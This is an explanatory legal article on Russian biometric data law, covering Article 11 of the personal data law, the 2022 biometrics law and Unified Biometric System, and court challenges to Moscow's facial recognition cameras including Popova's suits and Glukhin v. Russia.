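# Russian biometric data law and NtechLab's facial recognition business

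## What counts as biometric data in Russian law, and when consent is needed

NtechLab is a Russian company that makes facial recognition software. Such software turns each face in a photograph or video into a string of numbers, called a biometric vector, and compares it with the vectors of faces already on file. Moscow has used NtechLab's software in its street cameras, and other Russian regions and a number of shops have used it too. The company supplies the software, but the client usually runs the system.

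The main Russian statute on facial recognition systems is Federal Law No. 152-FZ *On Personal Data* (2006), whose Article 11 deals with biometric data. The 2022 biometrics law (572-FZ) adds rules for automated identification by face and voice, but the 2006 law still determines whether a picture of a face is biometric data and who must have the consent of the person in it.

### Why the duties fall on the client

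The personal data law places its duties on the operator. The September 2024 text defines an operator as a state or municipal body, a company or an individual that organises or carries out the processing of personal data, alone or with others, and also decides why the data are processed, which data are used and what is done with them. "Processing" covers nearly everything done with personal data, from recording and storage to transfer and deletion.

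Article 5 limits processing to specific purposes set in advance, forbids collecting more data than those purposes need, and requires storage to end once the operator has achieved them. Only whoever chose the purpose can follow these rules, so it makes practical sense to hold them responsible. A software firm that sells a licence and never handles the client's footage has no purpose of its own to declare, and under the statutory definition it processes no personal data.

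If the supplier hosts the system or runs searches for the client, it becomes a contractor under Article 6, which lets an operator have someone else process data, including under a state contract. The contractor must keep the data confidential and secure and follow the law's general principles, but it need not obtain anyone's consent. The operator answers to the people in the footage for what the contractor does, and a Russian contractor answers only to the operator. If challenged, the operator must prove that it had consent or another legal ground. NtechLab would take on the operator's duties only if it began to decide whose faces to look for and why.

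### Article 11: the rule and its exceptions

Under Article 11, data are biometric if they describe a person's physiological and biological features, they can be used to establish the person's identity, and the operator uses them for that purpose. An operator may process such data only with the person's written consent, unless an exception applies.

Written consent must meet much stricter requirements than ordinary consent, which can take any form that the operator can later prove. Under Article 9, the document must give the person's name, address and identity document details, including when and by whom the identity document was issued. It must name the operator and any contractor who will process the data. It must also state the purpose, the data covered, what will be done with the data, how long the consent lasts and how to withdraw it, and be signed on paper or electronically. A bank or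 an employer can collect such a form, but no one can collect it from everyone who walks past a camera, so biometric processing in a street is lawful only where an exception covers it.

Parliament has added to the list of exceptions several times. The list below is current as of November 2025 and includes the dates of the amending laws for the latest additions.

| Entered the list | Grounds for processing without consent |
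|---|---|
| By August 2013 | Readmission treaties (agreements on returning migrants); the administration of justice and enforcement of court decisions; legislation on defence, security, counter-terrorism, transport security, anti-corruption, operational-search activities, state service, the execution of criminal sentences, and exit from and entry to Russia |
| Between 2014 and 2023 | Compulsory state fingerprint registration; compulsory state genomic registration; legislation on citizenship and on notaries |
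| 28 December 2024 | Criminal procedure legislation |
| 23 May 2025 | Legislation on the legal status of foreign citizens and on the migration registration of foreigners and stateless people |

Operational-search activities, the item that matters most for police use of cameras, are covert and investigative measures under a separate law of 1995.

The list does not give the state a general exemption. For most items, it allows processing without consent "in cases provided for by" the legislation in question, which suggests that another statute must provide for the case. A bill now before the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, supports that reading. Legislation on the execution of criminal sentences has been on the list since at least 2013, and prisons already use biometrics to control passage through their checkpoints. Yet the deputy justice minister, Elena Ardabyeva, said in November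 2026 that the personal data law gives no power to process the biometrics of suspects, accused people and convicts without their consent, according to APN's *Duma committee recommends bill on processing biometric data of suspects and accused* (2026). The government's bill would give the prison system that power. The Duma passed it at first reading on 18 November, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Proposal to collect biometrics from suspects and convicts without their consent* (2026). Ardabyeva's remark is not conclusive, because a minister defending a bill has reasons to describe the existing law as inadequate, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mention in Article 11 is enough by itself.

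The article's third part, in force since 1 September 2022, prohibits anyone from requiring people to provide biometric data outside the listed exceptions. An operator also may not refuse service to a person who declines to provide it, if federal law does not make consent obligatory.

### The purpose test

The same photograph can be biometric data for one operator and ordinary personal data for another, because the definition depends on how the operator uses it. Roskomnadzor (2013), the federal regulator that supervises compliance with the personal data law, gave the fullest official account of this test in a clarification dated 30 August 2013.

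On this account, a photograph in an entry-control system is biometric, because a guard or the system compares it with the face of whoever presents the pass to check that the pass belongs to that person. The operator therefore needs written consent from employees and visitors. A photograph in a personnel file is not biometric, because the employer already knows whose file it is. A passport scan is biometric if the operator uses it to identify the holder, but not if the operator keeps it only to document that a particular person signed a contract.

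Roskomnadzor treated video from public places like X-rays in a medical record. A hospital does not use an X-ray to identify the patient, so the image is not biometric data while it is in the record. It becomes biometric data when investigators obtain it and use it for identification. Likewise, Article 11 does not cover footage of a public place until its owner passes it on to identify the people filmed. Until then, the general rules of the personal data law apply. The owner must have a specific purpose for filming and must warn visitors with signs, but does not need their consent.

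This clarification is no longer in force, according to the law firm Denuo's *Crucial judgment on biometric personal data* (2026). Roskomnadzor revoked it in a letter of 19 November 2021 that declared its earlier clarifications obsolete. The purpose test survived because it rests on the wording of Article 11, but Roskomnadzor has applied it unevenly, giving two answers about pass photographs that are difficult to reconcile. In a letter of February 2020, it classed the photograph on a pass as biometric. In March 2022, answering a question about a pass to the Erarta museum, it found that the photograph was not biometric by nature, because it did not record individual characteristics of the kind found in a thermal image of the face, an iris pattern or a fingerprint.

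The courts continue to look at purpose. On 11 March 2026 the Ryazan Regional Court decided the case of a man whose account on a classified-advertisements site had been blocked over suspicious activity. The site wanted a video of him turning his head to show that a real person controlled the account. The court held that this was not biometric processing, because the site was checking for a live person rather than identifying a particular one, and there was evidence that it had no technical means of identifying users from video. Denuo expects businesses to rely on the ruling for other kinds of filming. The reasoning about technical means works against a client of NtechLab, though, because the company's software is designed to identify people.

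The wording of Article 11 leaves it arguable whether data must actually be used for identification to count as biometric. The words "biometric personal data" appear in brackets after the first two conditions and before the one about use. Zyubanov, Shor and Dutko (2025), in *Processing of Biometric Data and Anti-Fraud in the Work of Financial Organisations*, therefore list actual use as only "possibly" part of the definition. They advise firms that do not aim to identify people to reduce their processing anyway, in case a regulator disagrees. They also point out that the statute sets no accuracy threshold and requires no special technology. A guard who compares a face with a photograph by eye is therefore processing biometric data. A program that only counts unique visitors may not be processing personal data at all.

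Some Russian lawyers think this result is backwards. In *Administrative-Law Protection of Biometric Personal Data*, a dissertation written at a police law institute in Belgorod, Karpushina (2026) proposes defining biometric data as the product of special technical processing carried out for identification or authentication. The European Union's data protection regulation defines it similarly. Under such a definition, raw footage would not count as biometric data but a vector computed to recognise someone would, regardless of who held either.

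### A street recording, step by step

Suppose that a city camera films a man breaking a shop window.

At first the recording is only stored on the city's server. The operator is the body that decides why the camera is there and how long the footage is kept. For Moscow's system, that is the city's Department of Information Technologies. Article 11 does not apply because nobody is trying to establish who the man is. The operator still needs one of the ordinary grounds in Article 6, such as performing functions that legislation assigns to it, and must respect the limits on purpose and storage.

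When the police then ask for the file, handing it over is itself processing. Article 7 forbids disclosure to third parties without consent unless federal law provides otherwise, which the Police Act of 2011 does. It entitles officers investigating criminal or administrative offences to make reasoned requests for information, including personal data, according to the survey of Russian law in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). The city remains the operator of its own copy, and the police become the operator of theirs. If the police want their copy to identify the man, the 2013 clarification would class it as biometric from this point.

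Finally, an officer runs the man's face through recognition software. The purpose is now clearly to establish identity, so the police, as operator, need either his written consent or an exception. If breaking the window was a crime, they can use the exception for operational-search activities, and since December 2024 they may also be able to use the one for criminal procedure. If it was only an administrative offence, the operational-search exception is unavailable, because the Constitutional Court ruled in 1998 that these activities may concern only criminal offences and that officers must stop at once if the matter turns out not to be criminal. The police would then have to rely on another exception, perhaps the one for the administration of justice. The Police Act lets them request a recording, but it does not obviously let them search it by face.

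The software supplier is not the operator at any of these stages. It takes no part in the processing if the police run the program on their own machines, and it is a contractor under Article 6 if its staff carry out the search on police instructions.

The last step differs for a private owner. A shop that searches its own recordings for a known thief's face both owns the footage and makes the identification. It has no operational-search powers and is unlikely to get the thief's written consent. Zyubanov and colleagues similarly argue that banks cannot lawfully build their own databases of fraudsters' biometrics.

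### Where live recognition breaks the sequence

The 2013 clarification assumes that time passes between filming and identification, and usually that the footage is passed to someone else. Live facial recognition removes that interval. The system compares people's faces with a list of wanted people as they pass, so the stream is never only footage while the comparison is running. According to the European Court of Human Rights, all of Moscow's cameras, about 175,000, had live recognition by 1 September 2020. By 2022 the city had more than 220,000 cameras.

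A live facial recognition system arguably processes the biometric data of everyone it scans, including passers-by who are not on the list and whom the operator never identifies. The software can find out that a person is not wanted only by computing a vector from that person's face and comparing it. Roskomnadzor considered a very similar question about fingerprint systems in the same clarification. It reasoned that a digital template made from a fingerprint is biometric data because the template describes a bodily feature and the system exists to establish identity. The same reasoning seems to apply to a template made from a face, so the clarification's lenient treatment of public video would not cover live facial recognition.

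The usual reply is that it doesn't matter for the police whether footage is biometric, because Article 11's exceptions cover their work either way. This seems right for a search for a suspect in a criminal case. In the Moscow metro, the exception for transport security also supports it. A 2017 government decree required video systems at stations in the highest security category to identify "target persons" at checkpoints, and gave the police and the Federal Security Service access to the data.

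The reply is weaker outside those cases. Operational-search activities do not extend it to administrative offences, and it is difficult to establish who the operator is. If the police draw up the wanted list while the Moscow IT Department runs the cameras and the comparison, they may well be joint operators, and a municipal technology department has no operational-search powers of its own. The city could answer that it acts only as a contractor for the police, which Article 6 allows if a contract or an official act specifies the data, the purposes and the permitted actions. Article 11 also doesn't limit who may go on a wanted list or for how long, so any such limit has to come from the legislation the exceptions refer to. The activist Alyona Popova and the protester Nikolay Glukhin both went to court over the use of Moscow's cameras against them.

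## The court challenges to Moscow's facial recognition cameras

Popova and Glukhin brought the best-known challenges to Moscow's cameras, Popova mainly in the Russian courts and Glukhin in Strasbourg. They and the other claimants sued the city, the police or the Russian state, but not NtechLab, which supplied the recognition software for the live system that Moscow launched on 1 January 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow court dismisses lawsuit to ban facial biometrics surveillance in the city*. Their choice of defendants is consistent with the law, which places its duties on the operator.

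### Popova's first suit

In April 2018 Popova, a women's rights activist, picketed the State Duma to protest against sexual harassment. A court fined her 20,000 roubles for breaking the rules on public events. The evidence included printouts from surveillance video that magnified her face 32 times, according to *The Advent of Facial Recognition* (Semivolos, 2023), a law review article on surveillance in Moscow. The police had detained Popova on the spot, so they did not need facial recognition to find her. According to Human Rights Watch's *Russian Activist Fights Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), she argued that the system had still analysed her face, and that this violated her privacy and put her at risk of later harassment.

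In October 2019, Popova sued the Moscow IT Department, the Moscow police and the regional office of Roskomnadzor. She argued mainly that processing her biometric data without written consent broke the personal data law. She asked the Savelovsky District Court to declare the city's use of facial recognition unlawful and to stop it throughout Moscow. She also wanted her biometric data deleted, with proof.

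The city's representative said that the police had identified Popova in person during the picket, and the defendants pointed out that she had no proof otherwise, according to Sherwin and Barysheva's *Russian court rejects facial recognition technology ban* (2019). "We do not have her biometric and personal data," a department official told the court, according to Interfax's *Court declines suit against Moscow authorities contesting legality of facial recognition system*. The official said there was no database to delete her from. The city also argued that no law prohibits the technology, that the cameras film only public places, and that only law enforcement, courts and lawyers can see the footage, according to TASS's *Court throws out lawsuit seeking to ban Moscow's facial recognition system*.

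The court dismissed the suit on 6 November 2019. Yarovenko, Shapovalova and Ismagilov (2021), three Russian legal scholars, describe its reasons in detail. The court accepted that photographs and video can be personal data, but noted that citizens are not among the objects of surveillance under the rules of the city's video storage centre. According to the court, the system compares camera images with a photograph supplied by the police, but the department does not receive the wanted person's name and has neither the technical means nor the legal power to work it out. The court concluded that without a procedure for identifying people, the images were not biometric data and nobody's written consent was necessary.

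According to Kalashnikova (2022), a master's student at Tomsk State University who compared the case with a British one, the court also reasoned that the system does not identify people, because it only estimates how similar two images are, with a probability of 65%.

This reasoning is weak. The court looked only at the department's part in the search. The police know whose photograph they sent, and they receive the match. Together, the two bodies identify the passer-by, which is the purpose that Article 11 describes. The point about probability would also mean that no facial recognition system processes biometric data, because they all work by scoring similarity. Kalashnikova also finds the judgment inconsistent, since the court said that the city collected personal data for lawful purposes and then that the information was not personal data.

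Popova appealed, and on 30 January 2020 the Moscow City Court upheld the dismissal. The court accepted that a camera near the Duma had captured her image, but held that this was not collection of biometric data because nobody had used the image directly to establish who she was. The ruling applies the purpose test in the ordinary way, and is easier to defend because the police had detained her in person. Under the same reasoning, a claimant who can prove that the system did match their face could still succeed.

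Yarovenko and colleagues think the courts were right because the Civil Code allows people to use someone's image without consent if it was taken in a place open to the public or serves a public interest. But that rule covers publishing and using pictures, not biometric processing, which has its own consent rule in Article 11.

In the British case, South Wales Police had twice scanned the face of Edward Bridges, who was not on their watch list. In September 2019 the High Court accepted that the system had taken biometric data from his face and interfered with his private life, but it found the interference lawful and proportionate. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found it unlawful because the rules left the police too much discretion. The British judges could examine the quality of the rules because they had first accepted that scanning a face produces biometric data, which the Moscow courts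 did not accept.

### The rally suit and the first Strasbourg application

Popova's second suit, filed with the opposition politician Vladimir Milov, avoided the factual problem in her first. On 29 September 2019, more than 20,000 people attended an authorised rally in Moscow in support of arrested protesters. To get in, they had to walk through metal detectors fitted with eye-level cameras. Popova and Milov said this was the first mass event in Russia where the authorities scanned everyone instead of looking for particular people, according to Meduza's *Claim filed against Russia at European Court of Human Rights* (2020).

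They asked the Tverskoy District Court to ban facial recognition at rallies and order the deletion of the data already collected, as Identity Week's *Russian activists challenge face recognition* reported. This time the city apparently admitted using the technology at the rally. Their lawyer, Kirill Koroteev of the human rights group Agora, said a department representative had confirmed it at a hearing in January 2020, according to Human Rights Watch. The department argued that nobody had used the data against any participant. Koroteev replied that the dispute was not about that.

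They lost on 3 March 2020, but accounts of the ruling differ. Reuters, in a report carried by The Moscow Times, said the court had found that the system did not violate citizens' privacy. Semivolos cites the ruling as one "to terminate" the proceedings, which normally ends a Russian administrative case without a decision on the merits. If the case was terminated in this way, the court never decided whether scanning a whole crowd is lawful. Koroteev took the outcome to mean that complaints about facial recognition had no legal protection in Russia. Semivolos's reference leads to an appeal file at the Moscow City Court, which suggests that the pair appealed, but the result of any appeal is unclear.

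By July 2020 Popova and Milov had applied to the European Court of Human Rights. They argued that mass recognition at the rally violated their rights to privacy and freedom of assembly, and that its use at an opposition event discriminated against them for their political views. They added that the police had no information suggesting the rally would turn violent.

The Court does not appear to have published a decision on this application. It could still do so, because it continues to decide cases about events before Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights (2026) reported 156 judgments concerning Russia in 2025, and it decided 313 applications by judgment between January and July 2026.

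### Camera data for sale

In Popova's first case, the city had assured the court that only authorised people could see the footage. But on 16 September 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, of the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, sued the Moscow IT Department, saying that she had easily obtained data on herself that was for sale on the dark web. The data came from 79 cameras and described her movements over a month. According to Human Rights Watch, the information was correct in 71% of cases.

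Roskomsvoboda had documented at least seven such leaks of Moscow residents' data that year. It also found that police officers got access to recognition data through web links that they could easily pass on. Investigators opened a criminal case against two law enforcement officials over the alleged sale of data. It is unclear how that case and Kuznetsova's suit ended.

If her account is right, the personal data law's duties of confidentiality did not stop officials with access from selling what they saw. Her account also undermines the reasoning in Popova's case. The department was still arguing in 2020 that the rules on biometric data did not apply, because it held no names and left identification to the police. Yet a buyer could get a month of one woman's movements from the system. More than a quarter of the sightings were wrong, so anyone relying on them would have placed her where she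 had not been.

### Protesters identified after the event

Police had long detained some protesters days or weeks after a demonstration, but this became much more common from 2020. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project that tracks political persecution, counted 219 such detentions in 39 regions in 2018, usually of one or two people per event. In 2021 police detained at least 454 people this way in 17 cities, according to Semivolos. They took people from workplaces, university classes and metro platforms. OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022) describes how one student, Artem Pugachev, woke to officers at his dormitory door in April 2021.

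The police rarely record that they used facial recognition. OVD-Info found that in case files they usually either attribute the identification to "operational-search activities" or report only that an officer "identified" someone in a video. The group therefore infers the use of facial recognition from the number of people detained, the fact that they aren't public figures, and remarks by officers. This is reasonable evidence that the police use the technology as a practice, but it can't show how they found any particular person.

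Russian courts have seldom questioned how the police use facial recognition. In June 2021 lawyers working with OVD-Info complained to the president's human rights council on behalf of 19 people whom the police had detained with the help of the technology. They argued that officers should have stopped searching once it was clear that the offences were only administrative, and that the judges had never asked how the officers recognised anyone. Semivolos notes that the Supreme Court, in cases about fines for not wearing masks, held that a recording can be enough to prove an administrative offence without expert evidence. This has made judges less likely to ask how the police identified someone.

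### Glukhin's protest and arrest

Nikolay Glukhin challenged this practice in an international court. On 23 August 2019 he rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The next day the metro police's anti-extremism unit found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. By 26 August the unit had his name and home address. Officers went to his home on 30 August while he was out, and arrested him at a metro station about an hour later. He said they told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him.

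The police charged him with an administrative offence. A solo demonstration in Russia normally needs no advance notice, but one using a "quickly (de)assembled object" does. The authorities decided that the cardboard figure was such an object. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, relying partly on screenshots from Telegram and the metro cameras. On appeal, he argued that the police could not lawfully use operational-search activities to investigate an administrative offence. The Moscow City Court replied that the police had gathered the evidence under the Police Act.

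### How the Court inferred facial recognition

Glukhin told the Strasbourg court that the police had used facial recognition first to identify him from images on Telegram and then to find him in the metro. He could not prove either use because Russian law did not require the police to record such searches or to let the person concerned see any record.

The European Court of Human Rights inferred the first use of facial recognition from indirect evidence. The Telegram pictures did not include his name, yet the police identified him in under two days. The police reported carrying out operational-search activities but did not specify which ones, and the Russian courts had dismissed his complaint about them with little explanation. When the Court asked specifically, the Russian government neither denied using the technology nor offered another explanation. OVD-Info's report also showed many similar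 cases.

There was less evidence for the second use, only Glukhin's account of what the officers had told him and the government's reliance on Decree 410, the 2017 decree on identifying "target persons" in the metro. The Court treated that reliance as an implicit admission. But the government also said that Glukhin's name was not on any list of wanted persons, and a live system can only find people whose faces are on a list. OVD-Info reports that, according to the authorities, he was on the wanted list. The Court did not resolve this, but accepted "in the particular circumstances of the case" that the police had used facial recognition.

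The inference seems fair, because only the police knew how they had found him. Under a stricter standard of proof, the state would have benefited from keeping no records.

### Which Russian laws allowed it

The Russian authorities cited four legal bases: the operational-search law, the Code of Administrative Offences, the Police Act and Decree 410. The Court rejected the first, because operational-search activities cover only crimes and Glukhin's offence was administrative.

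It accepted the others. The Code and the Police Act let officers collect evidence on administrative offences, and Decree 410 required the cameras. In stations with the highest security rating, the systems had to identify target persons, detect "target events" anywhere in the station, register passengers crossing the ticket barriers, send data in real time and store it for at least 30 days.

The Court dealt with this in a few lines, and its acceptance may apply only narrowly. Decree 410 concerns transport security, so it offers no obvious basis for live recognition in streets and courtyards. Like the Police Act, the provisions of the Code that the Court cited let officers request and use information but do not mention searching by face.

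Besides a basis in law, the Convention requires that the law be clear and protect people against abuse. The Court had "strong doubts" that Russian law did so. The government could not point to any ruling that read Article 11's exception for the administration of justice narrowly, so the exception seemed to cover any court proceedings, however minor. Russian law did not limit when the police could use facial recognition or whom they could look for. The government also named no procedure for authorising searches, no rules on storing the results, and no supervision or remedy.

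### The violations

The Court left those doubts unresolved and decided the case on whether the measures were "necessary in a democratic society". It considered facial recognition particularly intrusive and said that live recognition needs the highest level of justification. The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, so it needed extra protection. Glukhin's offence was minor, and he had acted peacefully, without endangering anyone or blocking traffic. Using the technology against him met no "pressing social need" and could discourage others from protesting. The Court unanimously found a violation of Article 8, the right to respect for private life.

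The Court also found a violation of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. It doubted that anyone could have foreseen a cardboard figure counting as a "quickly (de)assembled object". Even if the conviction was lawful, the Russian courts had punished Glukhin for failing to give notice without considering that his protest was peaceful and disrupted nothing. The Court awarded him €9,800 of the €15,000 he had claimed for non-pecuniary damage, and €6,400 for legal costs.

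### What the judgment left open

In *European Court of Human Rights*, ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation that intervened in the case, called the ruling "groundbreaking". The Court said expressly that it was deciding only whether the use of facial recognition against Glukhin was justified, not whether the technology is justified in general. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, Cocito (2024) criticises the Court for not asking whether facial recognition is compatible with the right to private life, and for saying little about how its different forms affect people. She suggests that the Court's silence may imply that live recognition need not be banned. She also points out that the Court did not consider how secret searches affect the fairness of a trial.

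The most important gap in the Glukhin judgment is that the Court examined only the interference with Glukhin's rights, although live recognition scans all passengers to find one, as Cocito notes. The Court quoted European Data Protection Board guidelines, under which scanning a face is an interference even if the system finds no match and deletes the template immediately, but it did not adopt that position. Popova and Milov's application raises the question directly, because they complained about the scanning of a whole crowd.

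The judgment still contradicts the Moscow courts on one point, because the Court described the police as extracting biometric data from Glukhin's images even though the recognition system belonged to the city.

### Compliance and later rulings

Russia stopped being a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022, nearly ten months before the judgment. The Court kept jurisdiction because the events took place before that date, but the Russian government had stopped communicating with it about the case in March 2022. The judgment became final on 4 October 2023, which gave Russia three months to pay, but there is no sign that it has. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers continues to supervise judgments against Russia, according to PILA's *ECtHR rules Russia violated freedom of expression and freedom of assembly rights* (2025), but supervision is of limited use against a state that is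 no longer a member.

Russia has not fixed the faults the Court found in Article 11. The law still has the exception for the administration of justice, and parliament has added to the list of exceptions twice since the judgment. A month after the ruling, OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) reported that the authorities were increasing their use of facial recognition for repression. OVD-Info knew of at least 595 cases against dissenters, including 141 in which the police detained people "preventively".

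No later judgment appears to have changed the legal position. The 2025 Strasbourg ruling that PILA describes concerned people punished for protesting during the pandemic, and the deciding question was whether the restrictions were proportionate. In Russia, the Ryazan court's decision of March 2026 applied the same purpose test as the appeal ruling against Popova. Under that test, a claimant who could prove that the police had identified them by face would have a stronger case than Popova did, but proving it would probably require a record that the police had no duty to keep.

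## The Unified Biometric System and the 2022 biometrics law

The disputes over Moscow's cameras all began before the 2022 biometrics law (572-FZ). Until that law, any organisation could automatically recognise people by face or voice with their written consent. Now most organisations must also work through the Unified Biometric System, a state database of face images and voice recordings.

### From a banking service to a state database

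The system started in 2018 as a service for banks. Levashov (2018) explained in *Features of Introducing Biometric Identification* that customers around the world were visiting branches less and banks needed a way to identify them remotely. A customer recorded their face and voice once and could then obtain services remotely. *Unified Biometric System*, a 2021 slide deck on the Association of Russian Banks website, says that the system checked the quality of each recording before storing it and used face and voice together to improve accuracy. Rostelecom, a state-controlled telecommunications company, ran the system at first.

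According to Karpushina, President Vladimir Putin told a 2021 conference on artificial intelligence that the state should keep biometric data in a single system and take responsibility for storing it. The Unified Biometric System became a state information system at the end of that year. In July 2022, legislators adopted a law requiring banks and state agencies to enter their clients' face images and voice samples into the central database. The law was due to take effect in March 2023 and did not require the clients' consent, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Russian Government's Advance on Biometric Data* (2022).

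Two weeks before the biometrics law of 29 December 2022, the government made the Centre for Biometric Technologies, a joint-stock company, the operator of the Unified Biometric System, according to *Compulsory and Voluntary Biometrics* by the legal scholar Mitianov (2024). Regional authorities and the institutions under them may run regional segments of the database.

### How recognition works under the law

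The law covers only face images and voice recordings, the only types of data listed in a government decree valid until 1 September 2027. A fingerprint intercom is therefore outside the law and needs only written consent under Article 11, as the Ministry of Digital Development confirmed in a letter of December 2023.

Mitianov (2025), in *Limitations of Public-Law Protection of Biometrics*, calls this a loophole. He argues that Article 15 of the law formally bans keeping any biometric data in commercial systems, so there is nowhere to store fingerprints lawfully. The ministry's reading is more convincing, because a law limited to faces and voices can hardly ban fingerprint readers. But under that reading, a building owner can avoid the strict rules by switching from faces to fingerprints, which people also cannot replace after a leak.

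The law treats identification and authentication differently. Zyubanov and colleagues distinguish them by what the operator already knows. In identification, the operator learns who a person is from the Unified Biometric System, which supplies details from the state login system for online government services. In authentication, the operator confirms that a person is someone already in its records.

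Mitianov instead describes identification as comparing one face with many, and authentication as comparing one with one. The two accounts differ on how to classify an office gate that picks out each employee from several thousand. This is identification under Mitianov's account, because the gate searches many faces, but authentication under the first, because the employer already holds everyone's details. The statutory definition favours the first account, because it describes authentication as a comparison with information the organisation already has.

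Only the Unified Biometric System may be used for identification. Authentication may take place either there or in the system of an accredited organisation, which compares biometric vectors obtained from the state database. The law prohibits all other automated identification and authentication by face or voice, unless an exclusion applies.

A bank that wants to recognise callers automatically by voice must make sure that each customer has a recording in the Unified Biometric System and has given the bank written consent. The bank can then use the state system or that of an accredited organisation.

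The Ministry of Digital Development accredits organisations to authenticate people, either for their own purposes or as a service to others. Before others may use its system, an organisation needs inspection reports from the federal bodies responsible for security and for the technical protection of information, according to the Bank of Russia's *On the Clarification of Part 12 of Article 16 of Federal Law No. 572-FZ*. The Bank of Russia inspects financial firms.

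These requirements have slowed adoption. In PLUSworld's *Biometrics 2.0*, Evgeny Zaika of the facial recognition developer VisionLabs said that more than a year after the new rules arrived, few ready-made products met all the standards. In October 2026 Tatyana Skvortsova, head of the ministry's digital identification department, called the cost and time of installation a "barrier", according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Biometrics users have made 450 million transactions* (2026).

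### The exclusions for public purposes and human involvement

Article 1 excludes two groups of cases from the law. The first is recognition for certain public purposes. According to Mitianov, these include intelligence and counter-intelligence, foreign policy, migration and registration records, identity documents, and protection against epidemics. He finds that these exclusions largely repeat the exceptions to consent in Article 11, but in more specific terms.

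The second group concerns human involvement, and lawyers describe it in different ways. According to Zyubanov and colleagues, the law excludes recognition done without biometric technology "and/or" with the participation of the operator's authorised official. Mitianov describes the exclusion as non-automated processing in which an official takes part. On Zyubanov and colleagues' reading, an organisation could run recognition software outside the state system if an authorised employee confirmed each match, whereas on Mitianov's, using the software would bring the organisation under the law.

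Zyubanov and colleagues limit their reading to cases where the employee has effective control, such as the power to interrupt the process or change the result before it becomes final. Their reading could still make much of the law ineffective, because an operator can set almost any system to ask a guard for confirmation. A cautious operator would not rely on this reading without a ruling from a court or regulator.

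Police use of city cameras probably falls within the first group. Mitianov treats police monitoring of crowds with facial recognition as "compulsory biometrics", which Article 11 permits without consent and Article 1 keeps out of the Unified Biometric System. The second group may also apply, because he says the cameras give a police officer at a control point the percentage match so the officer can decide what to do with it.

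The exclusions may not cover police searches for people suspected of administrative offences. If they closely follow Article 11, the exclusion for operational-search activities would not cover a search for someone like Nikolay Glukhin, whose offence was only administrative. Unless another exclusion applied, the police could search for such a person only through the state system and with that person's consent, which makes no sense for a wanted list. A Russian court would probably read the exclusions broadly to avoid that result.

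The exclusion also depends on the purpose of the search, so it does not cover every use of a city's cameras. A city that used the same software to check when its employees arrived at work would need to comply with the 2022 law.

### How an operator finds out which law applies

Zyubanov and colleagues set out seven questions for financial firms, but other organisations can use them too.

1. Are the data personal data? If not, neither law applies.
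2. Is the organisation the operator? If not, the actual operator must answer the remaining questions.
3. Do the data describe physiological or biological features that could establish someone's identity? If not, only the ordinary rules of the personal data law apply.
4. Does the operator use them to establish identity? If not, the ordinary rules most probably apply.
5. Does the technology alone decide whether there is a match? If a person has effective control over the decision, the personal data law applies alone, including Article 11.
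6. Does the system use a face or a voice? If it uses only something else, such as a fingerprint, the personal data law again applies alone.
7. Is the operator identifying or authenticating people? Both laws apply in either case, but the answer determines whether the operator may use an accredited organisation's system.

These questions give the following results for some of their examples.

| Activity | Law that applies |
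|---|---|
| A customer unlocks an app with the face recognition on their own phone | Possibly neither |
| Software compares a new customer's selfie with the photograph in their passport | Personal data law, ordinary rules |
| An employee searches cash machine photographs by eye for a known fraudster | Personal data law, including Article 11 |
| Software compares a caller's voice with a database of fraudsters | Both laws |

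The selfie example is open to challenge. Zyubanov and colleagues say that the software does not establish identity because it only checks whether two images match. But they treat a guard's check of a visitor against a pass photograph as biometric processing, and the guard is making the same kind of comparison. A bank that relies on the distinction between matching images and establishing identity should have another way to establish who the customer is. Zyubanov and colleagues set this as a condition when the bank compares images already in its files.

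The last example shows how much the law restricts private firms. Fraudsters are unlikely to enrol or sign consent forms, and Zyubanov and colleagues conclude that a firm cannot lawfully build its own biometric database of them instead.

### Whether enrolment is voluntary

Article 3 of the 2022 law repeats Article 11's bans on requiring biometric data and on refusing service to people who decline to provide them. It also lets people review their consents, withdraw them and demand deletion of their data. Mitianov considers this an improvement, because companies had previously been able to turn away customers who refused. The Russian Orthodox Church had also called for a right to refuse, according to Biometric Update's *Russian lawmakers okay legal framework for biometric data collection and processing*.

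Human Rights Watch objected in 2022 that banks would hand over clients' data to the state database without their consent. It also reported that the central bank was planning to stop people from opening accounts or applying for loans in mobile apps without biometric authentication, and thought the aim was probably to increase enrolment. The right to delete data partly answers the first objection, but it only helps people who know that their bank has transferred their data. The planned rule would have made refusal inconvenient but not impossible, since people might still have been able to open accounts at a branch.

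In 2024 Mitianov noted that people could sign their consent electronically in the Unified Biometric System's mobile app, but had to refuse in writing and in person at a public service centre. He recommended making the two procedures equal.

The right to refuse is weakest at high-security sites. Article 13 requires these sites to use the Unified Biometric System at their checkpoints, so enrolment is not voluntary for their employees, who cannot get in to work without it. Mitianov calls this "voluntary-compulsory" but defends it as protection against sabotage during the war in Ukraine.

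Public opinion has become more favourable. In a June 2023 survey by the pollster VTsIOM, 26% of Russians viewed giving biometric data positively and 32% negatively. By late 2024, about 40% viewed biometric identification positively and 29% negatively, according to Mitianov's 2025 article. The questions were worded differently, so the results are not strictly comparable. In the later survey, 42% trusted only state institutions to hold such data, 2% trusted only companies, and 44% trusted nobody.

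### Whether the state should hold the data

The government's main argument is that there were too many private collectors to trust. BRACE Law Firm's *Biometric Personal Data Regulation in Russia* (2023) describes how banks, fitness clubs and schools collected face images or voice recordings. People cannot change their faces after a leak, so each additional database is a lasting risk. Under the new system, an accredited organisation can work with vectors instead of the original recordings. RIA Novosti's *The future belongs to biometrics, the central bank believes* (2026) reports that Zulfia Kakhrumanova, a deputy chair of the central bank, has called biometrics the most secure way to identify people.

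A single database reduces the number of places where a leak can occur, but a leak from it could affect far more people. If Anna Kuznetsova's account of buying her own camera data is right, it weakens the assumption that officials are more careful than fitness clubs. Her data came from a different state system, though, so the incident doesn't prove that the Unified Biometric System is insecure.

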